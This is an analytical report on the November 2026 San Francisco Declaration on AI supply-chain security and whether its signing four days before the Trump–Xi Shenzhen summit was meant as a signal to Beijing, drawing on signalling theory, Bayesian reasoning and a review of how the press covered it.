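# The San Francisco Declaration as a US signal before the November 2026 Trump–Xi summit in Shenzhen

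## Pax Silica, the Trump–Xi meetings and what counts as a signal

On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partner countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, a statement on protecting the supply chains behind artificial intelligence. Four days later, President Donald Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen, with AI on the agenda. Reporters, including some at Korean newspapers, saw the signing as a US effort to rally its allies against China before the talks.

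Judging that reading requires knowing who makes what in the AI industry, what the State Department's existing AI coalition had already done, and how often Trump and Xi had been meeting. It also requires a working idea of what counts as a signal, because not everything governments do shortly before a summit is meant as a message.

### Who makes what

AI software runs in data centres, which are full of chips, cables and cooling equipment and use a lot of electricity. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean describes what AI depends on: chips, the undersea cables and satellites that connect them, and the minerals, water, power and patents that go into both. He argues that no country, including the United States, has all of this. Christopher Landau, the US deputy secretary of state, made the same point to partner governments in June 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted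 partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026).

A single advanced chip can depend on companies in several countries. An American company such as Nvidia designs it, a factory in Taiwan builds its billions of microscopic switches on a disc of silicon, and a South Korean firm may well supply the memory that sits beside it. The factory needs lithography machines, which use light to print the circuit patterns, and the most advanced of these come from a single Dutch company, ASML. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* treats ASML as the bottleneck for the whole industry.

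The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* lists what other US partners contribute: Japan and South Korea manufacture chips, Israel and Britain have niches in chip design, Australia has mineral reserves, and the Gulf states have energy and money to invest.

China is strongest nearer the start of the supply chain, in rare earths and other minerals. Rare earths are metals that manufacturers use in magnets, electronics and weapons. They occur in many countries, but the capacity to separate and refine them is scarce, and most of it is Chinese. China also controls much of the supply of gallium and germanium, which go into specialised chips, and of the graphite used in batteries. The Atlantic Council doubts that Australia and India can together meet the coalition's needs, and it recommends a fund to build refineries in the countries that mine the ore.

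So each side can hurt the other. Washington can block sales of chips and chipmaking machines, and Beijing can withhold minerals that the makers of those machines need.

### Pax Silica, from seven signatories to 25

Pax Silica is the State Department's initiative for coordinating partner countries on these supply chains. The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the compound manufacturers refine into silicon. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, designed and runs it.

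Seven countries signed the founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended but did not sign, The Korea Times reported in *US, Korea, other partners sign 'Pax Silica' declaration*. The signatories pledged to reduce "excessive dependencies", coordinate against dumping and overcapacity, and keep sensitive technology and infrastructure out of the wrong hands. The declaration is not binding and does not mention China, although dumping and overcapacity are standard American complaints about Chinese industry.

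Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined Pax Silica in January 2026. India signed in New Delhi on 20 February, which Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) presented as a sign of mending relations with Washington. Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway followed between March and early May. The largest group joined at a second Pax Silica summit in Washington in late June, and included the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan and several Latin American countries.

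The published membership totals for that week differ. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) gave nine newcomers and a total of 22, while Helberg put the total at 24 in an interview carried in Prokerala's *PaxSilica alliance expands to 24 countries* (2026). Helberg's figure is the better one, because seven founders, seven later arrivals and the ten new names on the State Department's own list, as reported in MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), make 24. Italy joined at the end of July, which fits the 25 signatories that ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* counts for August 2026. One of the 25 is the European Union, so "signatories" is a safer word than "countries". Taiwan, which fabricates most of the world's advanced chips, takes part without having signed.

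A second document, signed by 35 countries at the June summit, causes much confusion. Officials and reporters usually call it the AI Opportunity Statement, or sometimes just "the AI declaration". Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published it under its official title, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The founding declaration is about supply chains and whom to trust with them, while the June statement is mainly about how governments should treat AI, and it favours light regulation, cross-border investment and leadership by private companies. Helberg summed it up by telling the summit that governments should not see AI chiefly "through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

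A country can sign the AI text without becoming a party to Pax Silica, and vice versa. Estonia signed the AI text on 25 June and became an observer of Pax Silica, not a member, the same day, as its Ministry of Foreign Affairs explained in *the Pax Silica agreement is an opportunity to advance technology* (2026). The San Francisco Declaration of November is a third text, with fewer signatories than either.

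Most press coverage assumes that Pax Silica is aimed at China, and reducing dependence on China is plainly part of its purpose. The Atlantic Council sees it as an attempt to build a separate economic order, not just a demand that partners stop dealing with Beijing. It adds that people inside the Trump administration disagree about China and that the initiative could still move either way. A new declaration on AI supply chains would be similarly ambiguous as a signal before the November summit, because a coalition that wants its own mines and factories will produce much the same documents whether or not its members have Beijing in mind at the time.

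Pax Silica's members also seem to have put little into it so far. Bean, who is sympathetic, reports complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States, and he finds few tangible results by the summer of 2026. One result is PaxPass, a system for moving trusted cargo quickly through ports, starting in Panama. Washington has committed $50 million to it, which is small compared with the cost of a single large data centre.

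### The Trump–Xi meetings and the trade truce

Trump and Xi met four times between October 2025 and November 2026:

- 30 October 2025: Busan, South Korea
- 13–15 May 2026: Beijing
- 24–26 September 2026: Washington
- 19 November 2026: Shenzhen, China

Both governments knew much of this calendar well in advance, and anyone planning a diplomatic event for autumn 2026 could have known roughly which meetings it would fall near. In May the Washington think tank CSIS, in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, already expected four meetings between the leaders in 2026. It also noted that, at the state dinner in Beijing, Trump had invited Xi to the White House for 24 September. The Shenzhen meeting took place alongside the leaders' gathering of APEC (Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation), a forum of 21 economies that includes both countries.

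The Busan meeting produced the trade truce, and the White House set out both sides' commitments in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). China agreed to suspend the sweeping export controls on rare earths that it had announced three weeks earlier, on 9 October 2025, and to issue general export licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. It also agreed to suspend its retaliatory tariffs, drop its investigations of American chip companies and buy at least 25 million tonnes of US soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028.

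The United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points and kept further increases on hold, leaving a 10% "reciprocal" tariff in place. It also suspended for one year a rule that would have extended its export controls to affiliates of Chinese companies already on its restricted lists. That fact sheet is one government's triumphant account of the bargain, but the outline is clear enough: each side withdrew or suspended measures that it could later reimpose.

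The main American suspensions were due to expire on 10 November 2026, five days before the signing in San Francisco. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the truce had been extended to January 2027 by the time the leaders met in Shenzhen, where they agreed to maintain it. BigGo is a news aggregator, so the exact month should be treated with some caution. Either way, both governments were in the middle of a bargain over chips and minerals when the ten countries signed.

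### What "SI" means

Anyone who opens the San Francisco Declaration will find "SI", for super intelligence, where they expect "AI". The reason is an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which told federal agencies to replace the old term with the new one. Existing legal definitions stayed as they were, as the lawyer Jennifer Dickey explained in *AI by any other name?*

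Researchers and AI companies instead use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that outperforms people at nearly everything, and the two meanings have caused some confusion. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

In the declaration, then, SI means ordinary AI, and the term is not evidence that the ten governments were discussing machines more intelligent than people. It is not anti-Chinese either. According to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House claimed that Trump and Xi both agreed at their September summit to use the term. Chinese state media do not appear to have adopted it. The official news agency's English report on the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*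 (2026), has Xi speaking of artificial intelligence.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

In international relations, a signal is an act by which one government tries to tell another something about its intentions or resolve. The other side cannot see resolve directly, and a government with very little of it has good reason to pretend. If a threat has no direct costs, a government can make it whether or not it is determined, so the other side may learn nothing from it. Political scientists call this cheap talk. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) argues that such threats sometimes cannot change what the other side believes when the two are bitter adversaries. Two governments that both want to avoid an accident, however, can learn a lot from what they tell each other.

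James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) gives the standard account of how a government can overcome this problem. It distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A leader can sink costs, which means incurring them now regardless of what happens later. Fearon's example is mobilising troops. Or a leader can tie hands by doing something that costs little now but makes it painful to back down later. The usual example is a public promise that voters would punish the leader for breaking, a punishment Fearon calls an audience cost.

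A little algebra shows why either method can work. Suppose that winning a dispute is worth *V* to a government, and that outsiders do not know whether *V* is high or low. Take an act that costs *c* and, if the other side believes it, wins the dispute. A government with a high *V* will pay as long as *c* is smaller than *V*. A government with a low *V* will not pay if *c* is larger than what it stands to gain. So whenever

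*V*(low) < *c* < *V*(high)

the act separates the two, and anyone watching can tell which kind of government they are dealing with. If *c* is close to zero, both kinds will do it and the watcher learns nothing.

A government that ties its hands loses nothing at first and faces a penalty only if it backs down. It therefore expects to suffer the penalty only if it is bluffing. This helps to explain why leaders in Fearon's model do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs. Tying hands also carries a greater risk of war, because a leader who has made retreat painful may be unable to retreat when it would be wise.

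Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either kind of signal. He admitted that real crises do not always follow that logic, and later work has relaxed it. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilising an army both sinks costs and ties hands, because the government has to pay for the troops and is then more likely to win if it fights. Bluffing becomes possible again once a model allows for both effects. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that in practice governments mostly avoid binding themselves, however useful theorists think it would be.

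The distinction applies reasonably well outside war, although all of this work developed from the study of threats of war and a supply-chain declaration is very different from a mobilisation. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies it to institutions, which can serve as commitments or as costly signals.

A non-binding declaration is a weak signal on either count. Getting ten governments to agree on wording takes some staff time and goodwill, and a signatory that later ignores the text risks an awkward conversation with its partners. Funding commitments and export controls are somewhat stronger signals. A ban on selling chips costs American companies revenue from the day it takes effect, and a president may find it hard to lift without a domestic political fight. An act that demands little of the sender can still convey a message, but the receiver has less reason to believe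 it.

### Weighing the evidence

Cost bears on whether Beijing should have believed a signal. Whether anybody sent one is a separate matter, and on that the main evidence is a date. The rule for weighing such evidence is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in the form of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Let *H* be the hypothesis that US officials chose the date of the signing at least partly so that Beijing would notice it before the summit. Let *E* be the evidence, here that the signing came four days before the summit. The prior odds are the chance that *H* is true divided by the chance that it is false, as somebody would have judged them before looking at *E*. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing *E* if *H* is true, divided by the probability of seeing *E* if *H* is false. The posterior odds are what that person should believe afterwards. In symbols:

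P(*H* | *E*) / P(not *H* | *E*) = P(*H*) / P(not *H*) × P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*)

As a hypothetical example, if the timing is four times as likely under *H* as without it, a reader who starts with a 25% chance of a deliberate signal (odds of 1 to 3) ends at about 57% (4 to 3). A reader who starts at 50% ends at 80% (4 to 1). Both have reasoned correctly from the same calendar, but they still disagree because they started with different views of how this administration behaves.

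People tend to recognise that a signing four days before a summit is what a signal would look like, but misjudge the bottom half of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that timing if no signal was intended. Pax Silica gained at least one new signatory in every month from January to July 2026, and Trump and Xi met three times that year before the end of November. With signings and meetings this frequent, some are bound to fall close together by chance, and the more often that happens, the closer the ratio falls towards one.

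The founding declaration of Pax Silica does not name China. A diplomat who wanted to press Beijing without provoking it would have left the name out, and so would one who only wanted more suppliers of minerals. The omission therefore has a likelihood ratio of about one and should not change anyone's view of whether the declaration was meant to press Beijing.

A reader can multiply in more evidence as long as each piece is independent of the rest. Five newspapers that describe the signing as a move against China add very little if they all relied on the same briefing.

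In practice, nobody can reliably estimate most of these terms. The rule still helps show which facts are worth looking for, and it raises three questions about any act shortly before a Trump–Xi meeting.

1. Whom did the officials want to notice? Beijing is one possible audience. The partner governments are another, and so are American companies and Congress. An act meant to reassure Seoul is a signal too, but not the one the reporters had in mind.
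2. What did the act cost, either on the day or in the event of a retreat? The less it cost, the less Beijing could learn from it about American resolve.
3. What else explains the date? A conference already in the diary, a minister who happened to be in town or a deadline in some other negotiation would each make the timing likelier without any thought of Xi, and each one that turns up weakens the inference from the calendar.

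## What ten countries signed in San Francisco on 15 November 2026

Officials from ten countries signed the declaration on a Sunday, at a Pax Silica "Founders Retreat" that Jacob Helberg had convened in San Francisco. The signatories were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Helberg is an under secretary, ranking below the secretary of state and the deputy secretary, so the occasion was fairly junior compared with a meeting of two presidents. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which carries a report by the Indian news agency ANI, gives the fullest account of the text and of the State Department's press release.

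These were also the first ten countries to join Pax Silica, out of the 25 signatories that ITIF had counted by August. The name of the retreat fits this, if "founders" is read a little loosely. The Netherlands was not among them. Somebody choosing partners mainly to impress Beijing would have put it near the top of the list, because Chinese chipmakers badly want ASML's machines.

Washington wanted more European signatories. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). The Commission missed the ceremony because it had not obtained authority to sign in time. The list of ten therefore partly reflects how quickly each government could complete the formalities.

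Some of the first reports, apparently following the Financial Times, counted nine countries and left out Singapore. It is unclear why. Reporters may have counted only the United States' nine partners, or Singapore may have confirmed late. By 16 November, Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, listed all ten countries, including Singapore. Whether Singapore signed matters because it tries hard to avoid choosing between Washington and Beijing. However, it had already signed the founding text a year earlier, along with six other governments, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) records.

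### What the signatories agreed to protect

The declaration starts from the idea that economic security is fundamental to national security. It then defines two kinds of things the signatories will work together to protect.

One is "sensitive technologies", which covers goods, software, materials, knowledge, components, production inputs and manufacturing capabilities that are essential to AI supply chains. A technology is sensitive if its theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors could give somebody else a significant military or intelligence advantage, create undue economic leverage, or put national and economic security at risk.

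An ASML lithography machine would easily qualify, and so would the know-how of an engineer who can keep one running. The phrase about economic leverage broadens the definition considerably. Equipment for refining battery graphite might also count, even though graphite is not a military secret, because a country that controls most of the refining can pressure its customers.

The other category is "critical infrastructure", meaning the physical and digital systems that AI supply chains and essential services rely on. The examples are ports, terminals, transport networks, communications and logistics systems, computer networks, energy networks, and the digital platforms that companies use to coordinate them. The signatories worry about disruption, degradation, hostile control and the exposure of data passing through these systems. A port could be a concern even if it operates normally, because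 whoever runs its software can see what is in the containers.

Together, the two definitions cover a large part of a modern economy. Governments that run export controls normally use lists with technical thresholds, so that a customs officer can check whether a particular machine needs a licence. The San Francisco definitions give only general criteria, and Guancha notes that the signatories have no common control list. Three days before the signing, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that several EU governments had already complained about vague definitions.

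The Europeans did get one thing they wanted, a footnote in the published text saying that, for some participants, "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence. The Commission had asked for a note explaining that it understood the term this way.

### How the wording points at China

The signatories also recognised the importance of dealing with economic coercion, supply-chain disruption and "non-market policies and practices", trade officials' usual term for subsidies and state direction that distort competition. They agreed that buying from a wider range of trusted suppliers would reduce excessive dependence and make them all more resilient. They called for stronger enforcement of each country's own rules against undue access to, influence over or control of the two protected categories.

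The declaration does not name China. Each of its main phrases fits China well, but each could cover somebody else too.

| Wording | Why it fits China | Who else it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile actors | Washington has long accused Chinese companies of stealing and smuggling chip technology | Russia, Iran, North Korea, criminal hackers |
| Economic coercion | Beijing announced sweeping export controls on rare earths in October 2025 | Russia, which has cut off gas supplies; the United States, which uses tariffs and chip controls |
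| Non-market practices | Chinese subsidies and overcapacity are standard American complaints | Any government that subsidises its factories heavily, including some signatories |
| Excessive dependence | China refines most of the world's rare earths | Taiwan for making chips, the Netherlands for lithography, the United States for AI chips |
| Undue access, influence or control | Chinese companies own or equip ports and telephone networks in many countries | Any foreign owner whom a government distrusts |

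Several signatories have their own adversaries. Israel and the Gulf states would probably read the references to disrupted ports and energy networks with Iran in mind. Japan and South Korea face North Korean hackers, and Britain is concerned about Russian ships near its undersea cables. The word "actors" can also cover non-state groups.

Still, China is the only country that fits every row well. Russia and Iran can steal technology or damage a cable, and chipmakers use Russian palladium, but neither country refines nearly as wide a range of minerals as China or has a subsidised chip industry that worries Japanese or Korean manufacturers. A declaration aimed mainly at Russia or Iran would not need most of these clauses. So the reporters who took China to be the declaration's subject were right.

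The founding declaration of December 2025 helps in judging whether officials wrote the San Francisco declaration for the Shenzhen summit. In the copy published by the Government of Lithuania, the signatories already wanted to address non-market practices and to cooperate on enforcing their policies to protect "sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from undue access, influence, or control". The San Francisco declaration has a nearly identical enforcement clause and takes the names of its two protected categories from the earlier text. It appears mainly to add definitions and a set of working groups.

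NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* contains a sharper version of the December text, in which the same enforcement clause ends with "by countries or entities of concern" and the overcapacity is "state-backed". NE Global may have printed an earlier draft that the partners then softened, though that is a guess. Either way, American officials had tougher language available in November if they wanted to make a point to Beijing. "Hostile actors" sounds harsher than "countries or entities of concern", but it is less specific.

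The clauses that point at China are weak evidence of a message timed for the summit with Xi, because they would probably have been in the declaration even if the retreat had taken place in March.

### What Helberg said it was for

According to Guancha, Helberg told the Financial Times that the technology for designing a chip, the equipment for making it and the port that ships it may all be in different countries. He said the declaration was important because the participants had agreed to treat the security of all these things as a shared responsibility. He did not mention Xi or the summit in the remarks that Guancha carried.

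He has been blunter about Pax Silica as a whole. In a speech covered by New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*, he argued that the main question about AI is who will control its industrial foundations and who will have to depend on whoever does. "Dependency is vulnerability," he warned. The State Department used gentler language when it launched the initiative, calling it a "positive-sum partnership" that was "not about isolating others", as quoted in Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies*.

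These statements are barely compatible, since a coalition can reduce its members' dependence on China without trying to cut China off from anyone else. But they don't help much in deciding whether the signing was a signal. Officials who wanted Beijing to take note before the summit would not have needed to say so, and would have had some reason not to, since Trump was about to negotiate with Xi. Helberg's silence about Shenzhen is therefore roughly what one would expect whether or not the signing was a signal.

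His explanation does identify an audience, though, because an agreement to share responsibility for each other's ports and factories is addressed first to the governments that own them. The State Department made a similar point in its release, as quoted by Times of Oman, that the members had already agreed on principles and the declaration now gave them "a path to act". An official might say either of these things to partners who had started to wonder what Pax Silica was for.

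### Five working groups and no new obligations

The path to action consists of five proposed working groups:

- policies that favour innovation
- the adoption of AI across important industries
- cooperation on every layer of the supply chain, from materials to software
- "safe harbours" and hubs for supply-chain security
- the security and resilience of AI

The groups on innovation policy and adoption have little to do with China and continue the agenda of June's AI Opportunity Statement. The other three are closer to the declaration's main subject. Governments are most likely to discuss which technologies to withhold, and from whom, in the group on security and resilience.

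All five were only proposals at the signing. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the signatories did not specify how they would carry out their commitments or how Congress or the public could judge the results.

Nothing in the reported terms obliges a signatory to change a law or stop a sale. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) says the document imposes no immediate trade restrictions, and Guancha found no legally binding system of joint export limits on China. Guancha's judgement carries some weight because its article opens by describing the whole effort as aimed at China, and a site with that view had good reason to point out any binding restriction.

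The founding declaration also had no legal force, according to the European Commission, which described it as a political statement. Tao (2026) reports this in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Euronews.

The enforcement clause, which looks like the strongest part of the San Francisco text, refers to each country's own policies. A government could therefore comply by enforcing whatever export controls it has, even if it has hardly any. The United States already has some of the most extensive technology controls in the world, so stronger enforcement among its partners would suit Washington. The signatories promised to work towards stronger enforcement, and each decides how far to go.

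### The $250 million and the $50 million

Two sums of money are often linked to the declaration, but the official documents that Bureaucracy Times reviewed support much less than one might infer from these figures.

The larger one is the Pax Silica Fund. On 26 March 2026 the State Department announced it intended to allocate $250 million in foreign assistance to the fund, for critical minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. It said it would work with Congress on the allocation, and hoped private investors and sovereign-wealth funds would contribute too.

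Congress appropriates American public money, the department commits it by signing a grant or contract, and the recipient is eventually paid. An announced intention precedes all three stages, and the records do not show how much of the $250 million has reached any of them. The outside money was also uncertain. Bean mentions proposed investment through Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the Emirati fund Mubadala, and argues that the fund needs a few early successes and clear announcements.

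The full $250 million would also be modest for this industry. An advanced chip factory costs well over $10 billion, so the American contribution would pay for less than 3% of one.

The smaller sum is for the Panama cargo system, which the State Department calls the Silicon Highway. It appears to be the same project as PaxPass. The system would verify shipments cryptographically and use AI to estimate which cargo is risky. The department invited bids on 12 August and closed applications on 20 August.

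The official listing provides for up to three awards of at most $50 million each, or in theory $150 million in total, but gives the programme's estimated total funding as $0. The department described a total commitment of up to $50 million and told applicants that this amount would cover both the Panama pilot and a possible expansion to other countries.

Bureaucracy Times notes that the zero does not prove the money was unavailable, since somebody may just have left a box blank. But by 17 November the site had been unable to confirm that anybody had won an award or that work had begun. The $50 million is best understood as the most Washington has offered to spend, and some accounts of PaxPass go too far in describing it as money already committed.

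Both announcements also came months before the San Francisco retreat, and the signatories do not appear to have added any new money with the declaration. Neither sum can therefore count as money Washington spent in November to show Beijing it was serious.

The funding points to Congress as another possible audience. In material accompanying its spending plans for 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee asked the State Department for a strategy covering Pax Silica, foreign AI technology and economic security. Bureaucracy Times could not verify that the committee's request had become law. Even so, the under secretary needs senators to fund his initiative, so he has good reason to show them ten signatures and a plan of work regardless of the Trump–Xi summit.

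### What the signing cost

In Fearon's terms, the declaration sank almost no costs beyond diplomats' time and some flights to California. It did little to tie anybody's hands either. For a promise to bind a government, an audience has to be able to tell when the government has broken it. Suppose that a signatory would suffer a political penalty *a* if people saw it go back on its word, and that *q* is the probability that they would notice. The expected cost of backing down is then

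*q* × *a*

A president who bans the sale of a particular chip and later lifts the ban does so publicly, so *q* is close to one. The San Francisco signatories did not agree to a list of controlled goods or to any new restriction. If one of them sold an advanced machine to a Chinese company next year, its ministers could say that the machine was not sensitive or that the sale complied with their national rules, and they might well be right. With *q* near zero, the expected penalty is small even if the penalty for a proven breach would be large.

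Helberg's rank also weakened the signal. Audience costs fall most heavily on a leader who has made a promise in person, and a president can quietly drop an under secretary's project without much embarrassment. The American government would have signed this text whether it was determined to confront China over technology or about to trade the whole issue away for soybean purchases, so Beijing could not have told from the signature which it intended.

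*q* would rise sharply if the working group on security produced a common control list with technical thresholds, because outsiders could then check individual sales against the list. Agreeing on one would take further negotiation, and some of the likely European signatories were already resisting broad definitions.

Signing was probably riskier for some of the partners than for the United States. Japan, South Korea and Australia all export a great deal to China, and China has used trade to retaliate against all three in earlier disputes. By signing a text so plainly about China, they accepted some risk of further retaliation, though the risk was smaller because ten countries signed and the text didn't name China. Beijing could learn much more from this about how far Seoul or Canberra was prepared to go with Washington than about what Trump would do in Shenzhen.

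## Why reporters linked the signing to the summit, and how strong the inference is

The Financial Times reported the signing on 15 November, quoting Helberg, and much of the foreign coverage was a rewrite of that article. Two Korean versions went online within eight minutes of each other on Monday morning, still Sunday afternoon in San Francisco. Reporters working at that speed had little chance to ask American officials why they had picked that weekend.

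### How much of the coverage comes from one article

The first of the two Korean versions was Seo's *美·韓·日 등 9개국, 中 견제 AI 공급망 공동 방어* (2026), in the Seoul business daily Herald Business, and the second was Park's *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (2026), on the news site iNews24. The technology newspaper ETNews followed that evening with Song's *美, 韓·日 등 9개 동맹국과 中 견제할 AI 공급망 보호 협정 체결* (2026).

All three credit the Financial Times. So does Vinciguerra (2026), in *Pax Silica. Usa e alleati firmano l'intesa per una IA protetta*, an article for the Italian site Blitz Quotidiano. InternetUA took the text of *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026) from another Ukrainian outlet, which had taken it from the Financial Times. The Russian state agency Sputnik ran two reports in Chinese, crediting the Financial Times for *媒体：美国及盟友拟联手保护AI供应链，防范中国影响* (2026) and the State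 Department for *美國與其他九個國家簽署保護人工智能技術的宣言* (2026).

| Report | Source | Countries listed | Mentions the summit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald Business | Financial Times, plus a State Department statement | 9 | Yes |
| iNews24 | Financial Times | 9 | Yes |
| ETNews | Financial Times | 10 | Yes |
| Vinciguerra | Financial Times | 9 | Yes |
| InternetUA | Financial Times, through another site | 9 | Yes |
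| Sputnik, morning report | Financial Times | 9 | No |
| Sputnik, evening report | State Department | 10 | No |

Five of the six reports that drew on the Financial Times article mention the summit, and those five are in three languages, so the article probably mentioned it too. But each editor may have added it separately, since the summit was one of the biggest stories of the week.

These six reports amount to roughly one piece of evidence. If a reader starts at even odds and thinks one such article multiplies the odds of a deliberate signal by 1.5, treating all six as independent would raise the odds to about 11 to 1, while treating them as one article would raise them to only 3 to 2.

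Reporters with different starting points connected the signing to different things. In San Francisco, Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, paired it with demonstrations in the Philippines against a proposed Pax Silica hub the size of about 3,000 football fields. That pairing doesn't show that Helberg timed his retreat for the protests. The headline on Nippon.com, *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026), mentions neither China nor the summit. By contrast, 台灣大紀元's headline, *川習會前 美結盟多國護AI供應鏈* (2026), begins with the Trump–Xi meeting. 台灣大紀元 is the Taiwanese edition of the Epoch Times, which is very hostile to Beijing.

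### What the Korean reporters inferred

Herald Business reported that the signing came shortly before a Trump–Xi meeting on 19 November. It inferred that an American-led front to contain Chinese technology appeared to be widening, and supported this by pointing to the dispute over rare earths and American efforts to find other suppliers.

Park drew a slightly different conclusion, that Washington had brought in its allies to reaffirm its will to check China's influence over AI supply chains. The sentence ends with "is interpreted as", a common phrase in Korean journalism that leaves out who is doing the interpreting. ETNews printed almost the same sentence nine hours later but attributed the interpretation to "foreign media". The Financial Times may have written something similar and iNews24 dropped the credit, or ETNews may have added a credit to a sentence first written in Seoul. The wording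 is so similar that both reporters were probably working from the same Korean text.

All three mentioned the signing alongside the summit and described a policy of containing China, but none claimed that American officials had chosen the date because of the summit. Readers might infer that stronger claim from the headlines.

Reporters had also described that policy when no summit was near. In December 2025, The Korea Times presented the founding declaration as a response to China's growing weight in AI and critical minerals. Trump and Xi had met six weeks earlier and would not meet again for five months. In November 2026, Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* again made the rivalry its main theme. Reporters would very likely have called the San Francisco text anti-Chinese in any month, so their November coverage is weak evidence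 of why that date was chosen.

The rewriting also introduced some errors. Herald Business changed the State Department's "SI era", meaning the era of super intelligence, to the era of the industrial revolution, presumably because a person or translation program did not recognise the abbreviation. The article's photo caption dates Xi's White House visit to "last month", although he was there in September. The paper probably reused a caption from October.

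Those two errors are harmless, but others make the declaration look stronger than it is. Vinciguerra says the signatories agreed to create a joint list of technologies that need protection, but the declaration provides only general criteria. iNews24 and ETNews call it a *hyeopjeong*, a word for formal agreements between states, although it is a non-binding statement. A reader who relied on these versions would think Washington had obtained a fairly demanding commitment four days before the talks.

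### What American officials said about the date

No American official appears to have said publicly that the date was chosen for the summit. The Korean and Ukrainian reports carry several of Helberg's remarks to the Financial Times, all about the declaration itself. Besides his point about shared responsibility, he said a common view of what is sensitive would help governments decide where they need new suppliers. The State Department statement quoted by Herald Business was about Pax Silica entering a new phase.

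Helberg chose to speak to a newspaper read in every relevant capital, including Beijing. But officials publicise nearly everything they sign, and he also needed to impress partner governments and investors.

### Other reasons for a retreat in mid-November

Pax Silica's first anniversary was coming up on 12 December, and an official running a new initiative would want something new to show by then. The name "Founders Retreat" and the choice of the earliest members as signatories both suit an anniversary.

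However, the signing took place 27 days before the anniversary, and Helberg could have waited. But the anniversary falls on Saturday, 12 December 2026, two days before the G20 summit that Trump was due to host in Florida. That would have been a poor weekend to ask governments to send people to California.

The G20 was also the most likely occasion for the last of the four Trump–Xi meetings that CSIS had expected in 2026. If Helberg had held the signing on the anniversary, reporters could have written that Washington was rallying its allies two days before Trump met Xi.

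The retreat may also have had its own schedule. An organiser has to find dates that suit officials from ten governments, and those dates are hard to move once flights are booked. Helberg expected four more European signatures within days but went ahead with ten countries instead of waiting, which suggests that the date was fixed.

An official thinking about the Shenzhen summit might have refused to wait because signatures after 19 November would have come too late. An official whose guests were already on their way might also have refused. The decision to go ahead is therefore good evidence that the date was fixed, but it does little to show who or what fixed it.

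A third possibility is that the State Department was running its AI programme more or less separately from the White House's diplomacy with Xi. Pax Silica had its own momentum, and Helberg did not need a summit to start rallying other countries against China. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026) reports that in August the department had prepared a letter telling the 35 signatories of June's AI Opportunity Statement that they had to choose between the American coalition and Beijing's rival framework. The letter was much blunter than anything in the San Francisco text, and it came three months before the Shenzhen summit.

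The programme's largest event, the June gathering in Washington, was also far from any Trump–Xi meeting, coming almost six weeks after the Beijing summit and three months before the next one. IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reported Argentina among the new signatories there. No country seems to have joined between Italy's signature at the end of July and the San Francisco retreat, so there was apparently no signing around Xi's visit to the White House in September. If Washington regularly used these ceremonies to put pressure on Xi before meetings, September would have been an obvious time for one.

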